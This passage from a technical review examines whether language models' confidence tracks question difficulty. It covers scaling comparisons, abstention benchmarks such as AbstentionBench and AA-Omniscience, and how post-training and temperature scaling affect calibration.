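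The researchers also gave models ten-question quizzes and then asked them how many questions they had answered correctly. The psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy used the same method in a 2008 study, which provided the human data for comparison. People's estimates followed their scores more closely than the models' estimates did. The comparison is loose because the original quizzes were unavailable, so the models answered different questions.

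Results for Llama 3 8B make it possible to compare two sizes on the same quizzes.

| Questions | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | ECE, 8B | ECE, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 74% | 88% | 0.119 | 0.090 |
| High-school chemistry | 48% | 65% | 0.330 | 0.150 |
| High-school physics | 37% | 57% | 0.427 | 0.233 |
| Expert biology | 29% | 60% | 0.557 | 0.229 |
| Expert chemistry | 29% | 36% | 0.550 | 0.472 |
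| Expert physics | 34% | 36% | 0.467 | 0.456 |

The larger model had the lower ECE on every set, but the size of its advantage depended on how much more accurate it was. On expert biology, it answered 31% more of the questions correctly and its ECE was 33 points lower. On expert physics, the two models had about the same accuracy and about the same ECE.

The larger model was better calibrated on questions that were easier for it than for the smaller model, but barely better on questions that were still hard for both. This is some of the clearest evidence on whether size helps with hard questions, but the question sets are small, with only 70 questions in expert biology, and the comparison covers one pair of post-trained models.

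*Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper from the same research group, reported a different result. Small models were overconfident at every level of difficulty, while larger ones were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

This contrast may arise partly because few questions are easy enough for a small model to show underconfidence. People tend to become underconfident only above about 75% accuracy, and the smaller model got about a quarter of the questions wrong even on high-school biology, the easiest set for both models in the table above.

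That may not be the full explanation. In the data from Michael and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 91% of the SciQ questions right and was still 3 points overconfident, while the other ten models were all underconfident on that set. Small models may therefore be more prone to overconfidence even on easy questions. If so, the larger models' advantage is again on easy questions, since Wen and colleagues found that models of both sizes were overconfident on hard ones.

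### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues also tried asking for answers and confidence in separate prompts. In one prompt the model answers ten questions, and in the other it estimates how many of the same questions it could get right, without answering them. They call this answer-free confidence estimation.

Asking GPT-4o only for an estimate, without having it answer first, made its estimates more sensitive to difficulty. Between high-school biology and expert chemistry, its accuracy fell by about 56 points. Its estimate fell by 30 points when it answered first and by 48 points when it only estimated. On expert chemistry, the estimate was 69% when it answered first and 51% when it only estimated, with accuracy at 38% or 39% in both cases.

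Compared with asking for each answer and its confidence together, the method cut GPT-4o's average ECE over the nine sets from 0.23 to 0.13, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.33 to 0.14. (The paper's column of averages swaps these two models.)

The separate prompt could worsen calibration on easy questions. Llama 3 70B got 90% of college biology questions right, and its ECE was 0.171 with the separate prompt, compared with 0.050 when it answered first. Overconfidence can't exceed 10 points at 90% accuracy, so most of this error must have been underconfidence. Some of the gain on hard questions may therefore come from generally lower confidence, especially in the Llama and Claude models, whose estimates responded less to difficulty than GPT-4o's.

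An estimate that six out of ten answers will be right doesn't show which six, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a kind of task than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

In a small test of open-ended questions, GPT-4o was more confident on the question set where it was much less accurate. It answered 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 100 from SimpleQA. It got 74% right on Natural Questions, with 77% confidence, and 31% right on SimpleQA, with 87% confidence.

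With the separate prompt, GPT-4o's average confidence on SimpleQA fell to 25%, below its accuracy of 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for this result, which cannot be right, because the 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy means the ECE is at least 0.11. The improvement is still large. The low confidence suggests that GPT-4o could detect that these questions were hard for it, even though it reported high confidence after producing an answer.

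### Questions that get easier clue by clue

Another way to vary difficulty is to give more information about the same answer. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) did this with 243 quiz questions, each with at least five sentences of clues that start hard and get easier. One question begins with an artist who used a relative's DNA to clone part of a famous man's body, and ends by asking for a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o interrupted early to answer "Rodin statues", while a human team waited and correctly answered Van Gogh's self-portraits.

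The researchers held live contests in which 17 human teams played one another and three models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. Human players pressed a buzzer when they were ready. A model answered as soon as its confidence, based on token probabilities, passed a threshold the researchers had set for it.

All three models were overconfident early in the questions, when the clues were hardest. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams. Sung and colleagues conclude that people were generally less accurate than the models but better calibrated.

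Larger models showed no sign of being less overconfident on the hard clues. GPT-4 was the most overconfident of the three models early on, although it is probably far larger than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, and three models from two developers are too few to establish a trend.

The contests may also exaggerate how overconfident the models would be on ordinary hard questions. The researchers chose each model's threshold using older questions that were not designed to mislead models, so the threshold may have been too low for the new ones. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they wrote and tried to keep them wrong until near the end of each question. Their instructions also encouraged clues that produced confident wrong answers. If newer models share some of GPT-3.5's mistakes, their early overconfidence comes partly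 from how the writers built the questions.

The study's own calibration score, CalScore, is less useful than the contest results for judging overconfidence. It is based on the average of g × c, where c is the model's confidence and g is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It gives more weight to clues at which few human teams have answered correctly.

A model that is right half the time has an average g × c of zero whether it always reports 50% confidence or always reports 100%. Perfect calibration and 50 points of overconfidence therefore get the same score. At 60% accuracy, a model that always reports 100% scores higher (0.20) than one that always reports the correct 60% (0.12).

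### Whether models register difficulty internally

A model might report the same confidence on easy and hard questions because it doesn't detect the difference in difficulty, or because it detects the difference but doesn't use it when reporting confidence. GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA suggest the second explanation. Researchers have also looked for representations of difficulty inside models.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from the model's state after it had read the problem but before it began to answer. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some property from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network.

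On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty as estimated from human results. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the probe put the problems in exactly the right order. For programming problems, with difficulty also based on human results, the best correlation was 0.81. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, difficulty came from the error rates of language models, and the best correlation was only 0.58.

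Larger models had better probes. On the AMC problems, the correlation rose from about 0.82 to 0.89 across the range of sizes. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the formula

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

where ρ is the correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For the AMC problems α was 0.045, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have about 90% of the original gap from a perfect correlation. Starting at 0.82, the correlation would rise to only about 0.84. The trend was weaker still for GSM8K, where α was 0.020.

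Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that language models represent how difficult a problem is for humans better than how difficult it is for language models. That may be right, but the two kinds of difficulty label were for different sets of problems. The labels for model difficulty were for GSM8K problems, which are all fairly easy and so could be harder to rank by difficulty, whatever the source of the labels.

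Representing what people find hard is only part of what good calibration requires. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight language models failed on 500 AMC problems from the same collection. The rank correlation between these failure rates and human difficulty was 0.535, and it was 0.354 on HARP, another set of mathematics problems. A model could therefore represent human difficulty perfectly and still predict only moderately well which problems language models get wrong, and less well which ones it would get wrong itself.

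### Difficulty ratings and misleading questions

The simplest test of whether a model can tell which questions are hard is to ask it to rate their difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 models and, in a separate request, asked them to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by the difficulty rating the model gave.

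| Difficulty rating | Accuracy | Problems the model never solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 67% | 14% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% | 13% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% | 20% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38% | 42% |

The "never solved" column counts problems on which a model failed all ten of its attempts. The ratings identified a group of especially hard problems, but below about 6.5 they were almost unrelated to accuracy. The correlation between rating and accuracy over the whole scale was only −0.185.

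That figure may understate how well each model ranked the problems, because it combines ratings from all 38 models. If a strong model rates most problems 7 and a weak one rates most of them 4, the combined correlation will be weak even if each model orders the problems sensibly. The ratings are also not probabilities, so they can't show overconfidence directly.

Akimitsu then added an irrelevant passage to each problem, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, but the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on the 10-point scale. The change in ratings is uncertain (p = 0.07), but it gives no sign that the models recognised the added difficulty.

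Accuracy fell most in the group of problems with the lowest difficulty ratings, by about 18 points, compared with 6 points in the group with the highest. Some of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it. When Akimitsu excluded those cases, the loss still appeared to shrink as difficulty ratings rose, but the evidence was weaker.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests that this kind of difficulty, where a question looks ordinary but is likely to produce a mistake, would be the hardest to calibrate. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall than other models, but Akimitsu could not detect any difference in how much accuracy the two groups lost because of the irrelevant passage.

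### Signs of difficulty in a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour can be a better guide to difficulty than its token probabilities. Bao and colleagues compared several signals with the share of other models that failed each problem. One signal was inconsistency, which they measured by rewording each problem in seven ways and checking how often pairs of answers disagreed. The others were semantic entropy, solution length, and the average uncertainty of the model's token predictions.

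| Signal | AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | AMC, correct answers only | HARP, correct answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistency after rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

The figures are rank correlations with difficulty, averaged over the models tested. Inconsistency, semantic entropy and solution length correlated moderately with difficulty, even on problems that the model answered correctly. Token uncertainty correlated much more weakly, perhaps because it averages over every word of a solution, including many that have little to do with the answer.

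In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly solved an equation involving complex numbers that 75% of the models in the comparison got wrong. Its answer gave no hint of how easily it could have been wrong, but when the researchers reworded the problem, the model gave the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and no usable answer twice.

Signals like these could make confidence more responsive to difficulty, but they would first have to be converted into probabilities. A rank correlation shows that harder problems tend to produce more disagreement or longer solutions, but it doesn't give the probability of a correct answer at a given level of disagreement or solution length. Bao and colleagues also did not test whether the signals improve with model size.

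## Whether larger models decline questions they cannot answer

A model that is unsure can decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", asking for a missing detail or pointing out a mistake in the question. The questions a model declines are evidence about its confidence, because a model that mostly declines questions it would get wrong must have some way of telling them apart from those it would get right.

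Whether a model declines a question depends on its confidence and on a threshold, the lowest confidence at which it will answer. Post-training or a change of prompt can move the threshold without making the confidence more accurate, so the rate of declining does not measure calibration. Developers also train models to refuse some requests for other reasons, such as safety.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 50% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the other 30. The table shows the expected results at three thresholds.

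| Lowest confidence for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 51 | 19 | 30 | 39% |
| 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

The last column is i / (a + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and a is the number of questions the model avoided. In the middle row it is 19 / (30 + 19), or 39%. The model's calibration is perfect in every row, yet this share ranges from 6% to 100%.

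The share can also rise just because a model knows more. Suppose a larger model, also perfectly calibrated, has a 90% chance of being right on 80 of the questions and a 50% chance on the other 20. With a threshold of 30%, it answers all 100 questions, getting 82 right and 18 wrong. It makes one fewer mistake than the smaller model with the same threshold, but its share is 100% instead of 39%.

### Avoidance in models up to GPT-4

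The most detailed study of how model size relates to declining questions is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). It covers 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open project. The smallest model with a disclosed size had 350 million parameters, and the most capable was GPT-4.

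The models worked on five kinds of task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Basis for difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How obscure the given city is |
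| Science | Answer basic to graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

To put the tasks on one scale, the researchers surveyed people about how hard they expected the questions to be. They then converted each task's difficulty measure into a score, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. Most participants were not experts, so the scores are high for some tasks.

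Each model received every item in 15 wordings, and software sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, hedges and any text that did not answer the question.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so people's expectations were a good guide to where the models would fail. In most cases avoidance did not rise with difficulty, as it should have if the models had been declining what they couldn't do. The last three GPT models avoided harder items slightly more often on anagrams, locality and science, but the correlations were weak. In some other cases avoidance rose at first and then levelled off. Wrong answers therefore became more common as items got harder, and at no level of difficulty could a model be relied on either to be right or to decline.

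How a model's rate of avoidance changes with question difficulty is more informative than its overall rate. If a model declines to answer below a fixed confidence threshold, and its confidence falls as questions get harder, it should decline more of the hard ones. When it doesn't, either its confidence hardly fell or it was willing to answer at almost any confidence. Zhou and colleagues did not record confidence, so we can't tell which from their results. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions, which fits either explanation.

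Newer models improved mainly on medium and hard items. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo on these, but showed no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right on any task, after science scores were corrected for lucky guesses. Only GPT-4 on science was reliable on easy items, with almost perfect results up to medium difficulty. A user who trusted these models on questions that looked easy would usually still have encountered errors.

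### Separating size from tuning

Nine pairs of models help to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. Three sizes of Llama 2 and six of BLOOM were available both as a base model and as a post-trained version with the same pretraining. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers, a difference that size cannot explain.

Zhou and colleagues plotted results against training compute, with separate trends for base and post-trained models. Accuracy rose with compute, but wrong answers did not become less common, and among base models they became considerably more common. Among responses that were not correct, the share that were wrong rather than avoidant, i / (a + i), also rose.

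Larger models could show that trend without being worse calibrated. In the invented example, a model with a threshold of 30% declines the 30 questions on which it has a 10% chance of being right. If a larger model has the same threshold but a 50% chance on those questions, it will answer them all and get about 15 wrong. Wrong answers become more common even though its confidence is accurate.

A bigger problem is that much of the avoidance in base models was not caution. The study counts it as avoidance when a model responds with something that isn't an answer, as a base model may do when given an anagram. A larger or post-trained model that has learned the expected format will score lower on avoidance even if it is no more willing to guess.

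Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that base models tended to produce such malformed output. When they examined the types of avoidance, they found that post-trained models produced less of it and more statements that they did not know the answer. They call this a positive trend but say it was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall drop in avoidance.

Counting malformed text as avoidance makes some sense for users, since hardly anyone would mistake it for an answer. But it makes the comparison between base and post-trained models weak evidence about confidence. Comparisons among post-trained models should be less affected. Among these models, avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and fell again with GPT-4.

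### Whether people notice the errors

The increase in wrong answers would matter less if users could spot them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or whether they were unsure. Of the mistakes participants could make, judging a wrong answer to be correct is the dangerous one.

People rarely accepted wrong answers as correct on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On the other tasks, this mistake was not rare enough to be safe at any level of difficulty. Participants could recognise that an item was hard, but this did not make them more likely to reject the answer, so they did not compensate for the models' failure to decline hard questions.

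The participants were mostly non-experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more of the errors in chemistry.

### Questions that no model can answer

All the questions in that study have answers, so a larger model may be able to answer some that a smaller one should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that have no definite answer as posed. One is about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but it leaves out the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, call for an opinion, or concern something nobody knows. Extra knowledge doesn't make most of these questions answerable, so a larger model should usually decline them too.

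The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the information needed to solve mathematics and science problems, and they kept the originals for comparison. They mainly measured how often a model abstained when it should have, and they counted a caveat or a request for clarification as abstaining.

Llama 3.1 Instruct models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same average rate. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or an answer, and was right about 88% of the time. If it erred equally often on both kinds of response, its errors would make a real difference between models look about a quarter smaller, which isn't enough to hide a large effect.

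More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more often on grade-school math problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

Post-training had mixed effects on abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a model from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the model abstain more often in most situations, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention when the question left out necessary details. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. Such rewards favour a definite answer, much as ordinary benchmarks reward guessing.

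Training models to reason had a clearer effect. Abstention fell by 24% on average in two reasoning models compared with the Instruct models they came from. The reasoning models were a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and s1.1, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the focus of the reasoning training, and the models often invented the missing information.

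When s1.1 could use more tokens for reasoning, up to 4,096, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often on one mathematics dataset and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. In such cases the model has some of the information it needs to decline, so the failure comes from its tendency to answer as well as its limited ability to detect the problem.

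A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. Since the prompt added no facts about the questions, the models had originally failed to abstain at least partly because they answered too readily. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

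Their results concern hard questions in which the model has to notice a defect in the question itself. Recognizing that it does not know a fact, such as a date, is a different task, and a model could be good at only one of them.

### Guessing on factual questions in 2026

AA-Omniscience tests the second ability. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The researchers selected questions that were difficult for leading models. Models cannot use search, and the prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

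Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. What the company calls the hallucination rate is

guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

where p is the number of partly correct answers. This is close to the measure in the earlier study, with partly correct answers added below the line. "Guessing" is a loose name for it, because a wrong answer counts whether the model had doubts or was sure of a misconception.

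The test also has a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This is equivalent to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold set at 50%.

In the first results, from late 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, which tied for the highest accuracy, but its guessing rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest product tier, got only 16% right, but its guessing rate was 26%. These figures imply net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku. Haiku scored higher, despite knowing fewer answers, because it declined more often.

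The leading models improved greatly over the next year but still differed in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy.

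The table adds Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores using the formulas above.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
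| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score. Fable answered far more questions correctly, but its extra wrong answers cancelled out the gain. When Argon gave a definite answer, it was right about 96% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable.

General capability does not explain these differences. Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are only a few points apart on the company's overall index, but their guessing rates range from 11% to 59%. Both Gemini models are cautious, which suggests that Google trained or configured them to decline more readily.

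Accuracy on this test depends on willingness to answer as well as knowledge, because a declined question can't count as right. The results therefore don't show that Argon knows much less than Fable. When Argon came out in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model that scored far lower on the overall index. The reason may be that Argon declined questions it would often have got right.

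Opus 5.5, on the other hand, seems to have answered too readily for this scoring system. It gave about 20 more definite answers per 100 questions than Carbon, with about 7 more right and 13 more wrong. If the two models did equally well on the questions Carbon answered, Opus got little more than a third of the extra ones right, well below the 50% above which answering raises the expected score. This estimate is rough because the two models don't know the same facts. A cleaner test would make each model answer every question, then check whether it got the ones it had chosen to decline wrong.

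Guessing rates can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. This suggests that OpenAI changed how readily the model answers, or that the model became better at recognising what it doesn't know. We can't tell which from the rate alone. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

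The choice of questions also affects the measured guessing rate. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's guessing rate fell from 15% on the old set to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51% to 50%. This may be because faulty questions can cause good answers to be marked wrong, and such cases would make up a larger share of the errors of a model that makes few.

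None of these companies discloses how large its models are, so the figures give little direct evidence about size. In OpenAI's November release, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed slightly less often than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 55%. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%. A model needs very little knowledge to achieve a low guessing rate. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

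## Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training

Testing one model before and after post-training holds its size and pretraining fixed. In these tests, post-training usually raises confidence more than accuracy. The comparisons provide less evidence on whether calibration worsens more in small models than in large ones, or more on hard questions than on easy ones.

Early evidence suggested that miscalibration from post-training was easy to correct. In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested their models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature to a single value, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

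OpenAI published a better-known comparison in 2023. On part of MMLU's set of exam-style questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Both figures count all four options of each question, which, as explained earlier, can roughly halve the measured error. If it did here, GPT-4's confidence in its chosen answers was off by 1 or 2 percentage points before post-training and about 15 after.

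In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) credit the GPT-4 result with helping to establish calibration as the standard test of a model's confidence. But that result covers only one model and doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

### What a single temperature can repair

The temperature scaling described earlier amounts to replacing the probability p_k of each option with

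p_k(T) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the options. If a model gives one option 97% and each of the other three 1%, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 68% and 11%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

The success of a single temperature suggests that RLHF mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities. If RLHF had only raised every probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled, a temperature of 2.5 would recover the base model's probabilities on every question, easy or hard. Kadavath and colleagues mention an earlier result consistent with this, in which RLHF models' scores on a gender bias test were similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature.

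Uniform sharpening would not harm calibration most on the hardest questions. The table shows the effect of raising probabilities to the power of 2.5 for a hypothetical base model that is perfectly calibrated on four-option questions and splits the probability not given to its top answer evenly among the other three.

| Confidence and accuracy before | Confidence after | Overconfidence after (points) |
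| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 40% | 65% | 25 |
| 55% | 90% | 35 |
| 70% | 98% | 28 |
| 85% | 99.7% | 15 |

Post-training damages calibration most when the model is neither purely guessing nor nearly certain. When it is purely guessing, it has no preference among the answers for post-training to strengthen, and when it is nearly certain, its confidence has little room to rise.

The effect of size would then depend on the question. If the chance of a right answer is 55% for a smaller model and 85% for a larger one, sharpening hurts the larger model less. If the chances are 25% and 55%, sharpening hurts the larger model more, even though it is more likely to be right.

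Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Suppose, for example, that an assistant reports 80% confidence on every question in a test. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and it gets 92% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. It is therefore 12 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

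Overall accuracy is 76%, so the best single correction lowers the confidence from 80% to 76%. ECE falls from 0.04 to zero, but the assistant is now 16 points underconfident on the easy questions and 16 points overconfident on the hard ones. Any rule that uses only the confidence has this limit, because it must assign the same new value to both kinds of question. With more than two options, temperature scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but it still uses one constant for every question.

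### Corrections that can vary with the question

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added one extra layer to a post-trained model. The layer uses the model's internal state to set a temperature for each token. During training, it learned to raise the probability of the model's most probable token when that token was right, and to move the probabilities towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary when it was wrong.

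They trained the layer on a general set of instructions and responses, then tested it on other questions. The table gives the results for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

| Questions | Size | Accuracy | ECE, no correction | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 59% | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 68% | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| MMLU | 7B | 47% | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
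| MMLU | 13B | 53% | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 32% | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 37% | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, a single temperature removed more than half of the error on TriviaQA, the easiest set, but less than a tenth of the error on TruthfulQA, the hardest. The adaptive method removed about 60% of the error on TruthfulQA.

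We would expect this pattern if hard questions needed a stronger correction, but the experiment isn't a clean test of that. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature to ordinary text, in which only a few tokens carry facts, so the correction may have been too weak for easy questions as well as hard ones. TruthfulQA is also unusual in that its questions are hard because they target common misconceptions.

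On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, the adaptive method cut the 13-billion-parameter model's ECE by more than half but left its Brier score unchanged at 0.200. This implies that the model's confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Using a single temperature instead improved the Brier score to 0.185.

A single temperature works much better when researchers fit it to the right kind of question. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted one using MMLU questions with known answers. It cut ECE from 0.108 to 0.015 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B. These are averages over all of MMLU, so they could hide opposite errors on its easy and hard questions, as in the example with 76% confidence.

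Another option is to retrain the assistant. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B was significantly overconfident after direct preference optimization, and reduced the overconfidence with further fine-tuning. They also describe a "non-calibratable regime", which models enter as developers fine-tune them further for better performance. For models in this regime, they add a penalty on ECE to the training loss.

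Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could make the model less confident on hard questions than on easy ones. But a penalty on ECE doesn't require this, because the assistant that reports 76% on every question has an ECE of zero.

### How post-training raises confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models expressed more overconfidence after RLHF than before. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a separate model that learns from human comparisons to score responses. The paper found that reward models favoured responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality, so an assistant trained to earn high scores learns to state high confidence. One of the paper's remedies adds confidence scores to the comparisons used to train the reward model, so that it learns to favour high confidence only in better responses.

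Rewarding confidence itself would harm calibration most on hard questions. If a response earned a bonus for every extra point of stated confidence, right or wrong, the assistant would do best by always stating 100%. Its overconfidence would then equal its error rate, which is highest on hard questions. Real training may stop long before this point. Uniform sharpening, by contrast, harms calibration most on questions of medium difficulty.

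Xiao and colleagues propose a different cause, preference collapse, in which optimising for human preferences leads the model to ignore other answers that might be correct and so concentrate its probability on one.

Overconfidence can also come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted the training questions from a science dataset into those that Llama 3 8B could already answer and those it couldn't. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets that mixed the two in different proportions. The more known questions a set contained, the worse calibrated the model became, on that dataset and on others.

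When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence continued to rise. Average confidence eventually exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the AUROC was 0.85 for training on unknown questions and 0.77 for known ones.

This may be one reason post-training might harm calibration more in larger models. A larger model already knows more of the answers in any training set, so training on the same set may raise its confidence without improving its accuracy much. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models' prior knowledge expands. But they started from instruction-tuned models. Removing known questions also didn't reliably help, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

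Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version gave to the answer options at each layer. On MMLU questions where the two versions chose the same answer, these probabilities stayed similar through most of the network, but the post-trained version ended with higher confidence. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer.

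Uniform sharpening can't explain the second group, because it never changes which option is most probable. Such changes matter for methods that try to correct the assistant's confidence by copying the base model's. If the base model prefers B and the assistant prefers C, the base model's confidence is in B, and Luo and colleagues warn that matching it can make the assistant underconfident.

Their experiments support the warning. Fitting a temperature to match the assistant's probabilities to the base model's on all questions barely reduced the assistant's ECE, from 0.108 to 0.103. An earlier method that used only questions on which the two models agreed reduced it to 0.078. Their own method, which also compares how confidence develops through the layers, reduced it to 0.029 without needing to know the correct answers.

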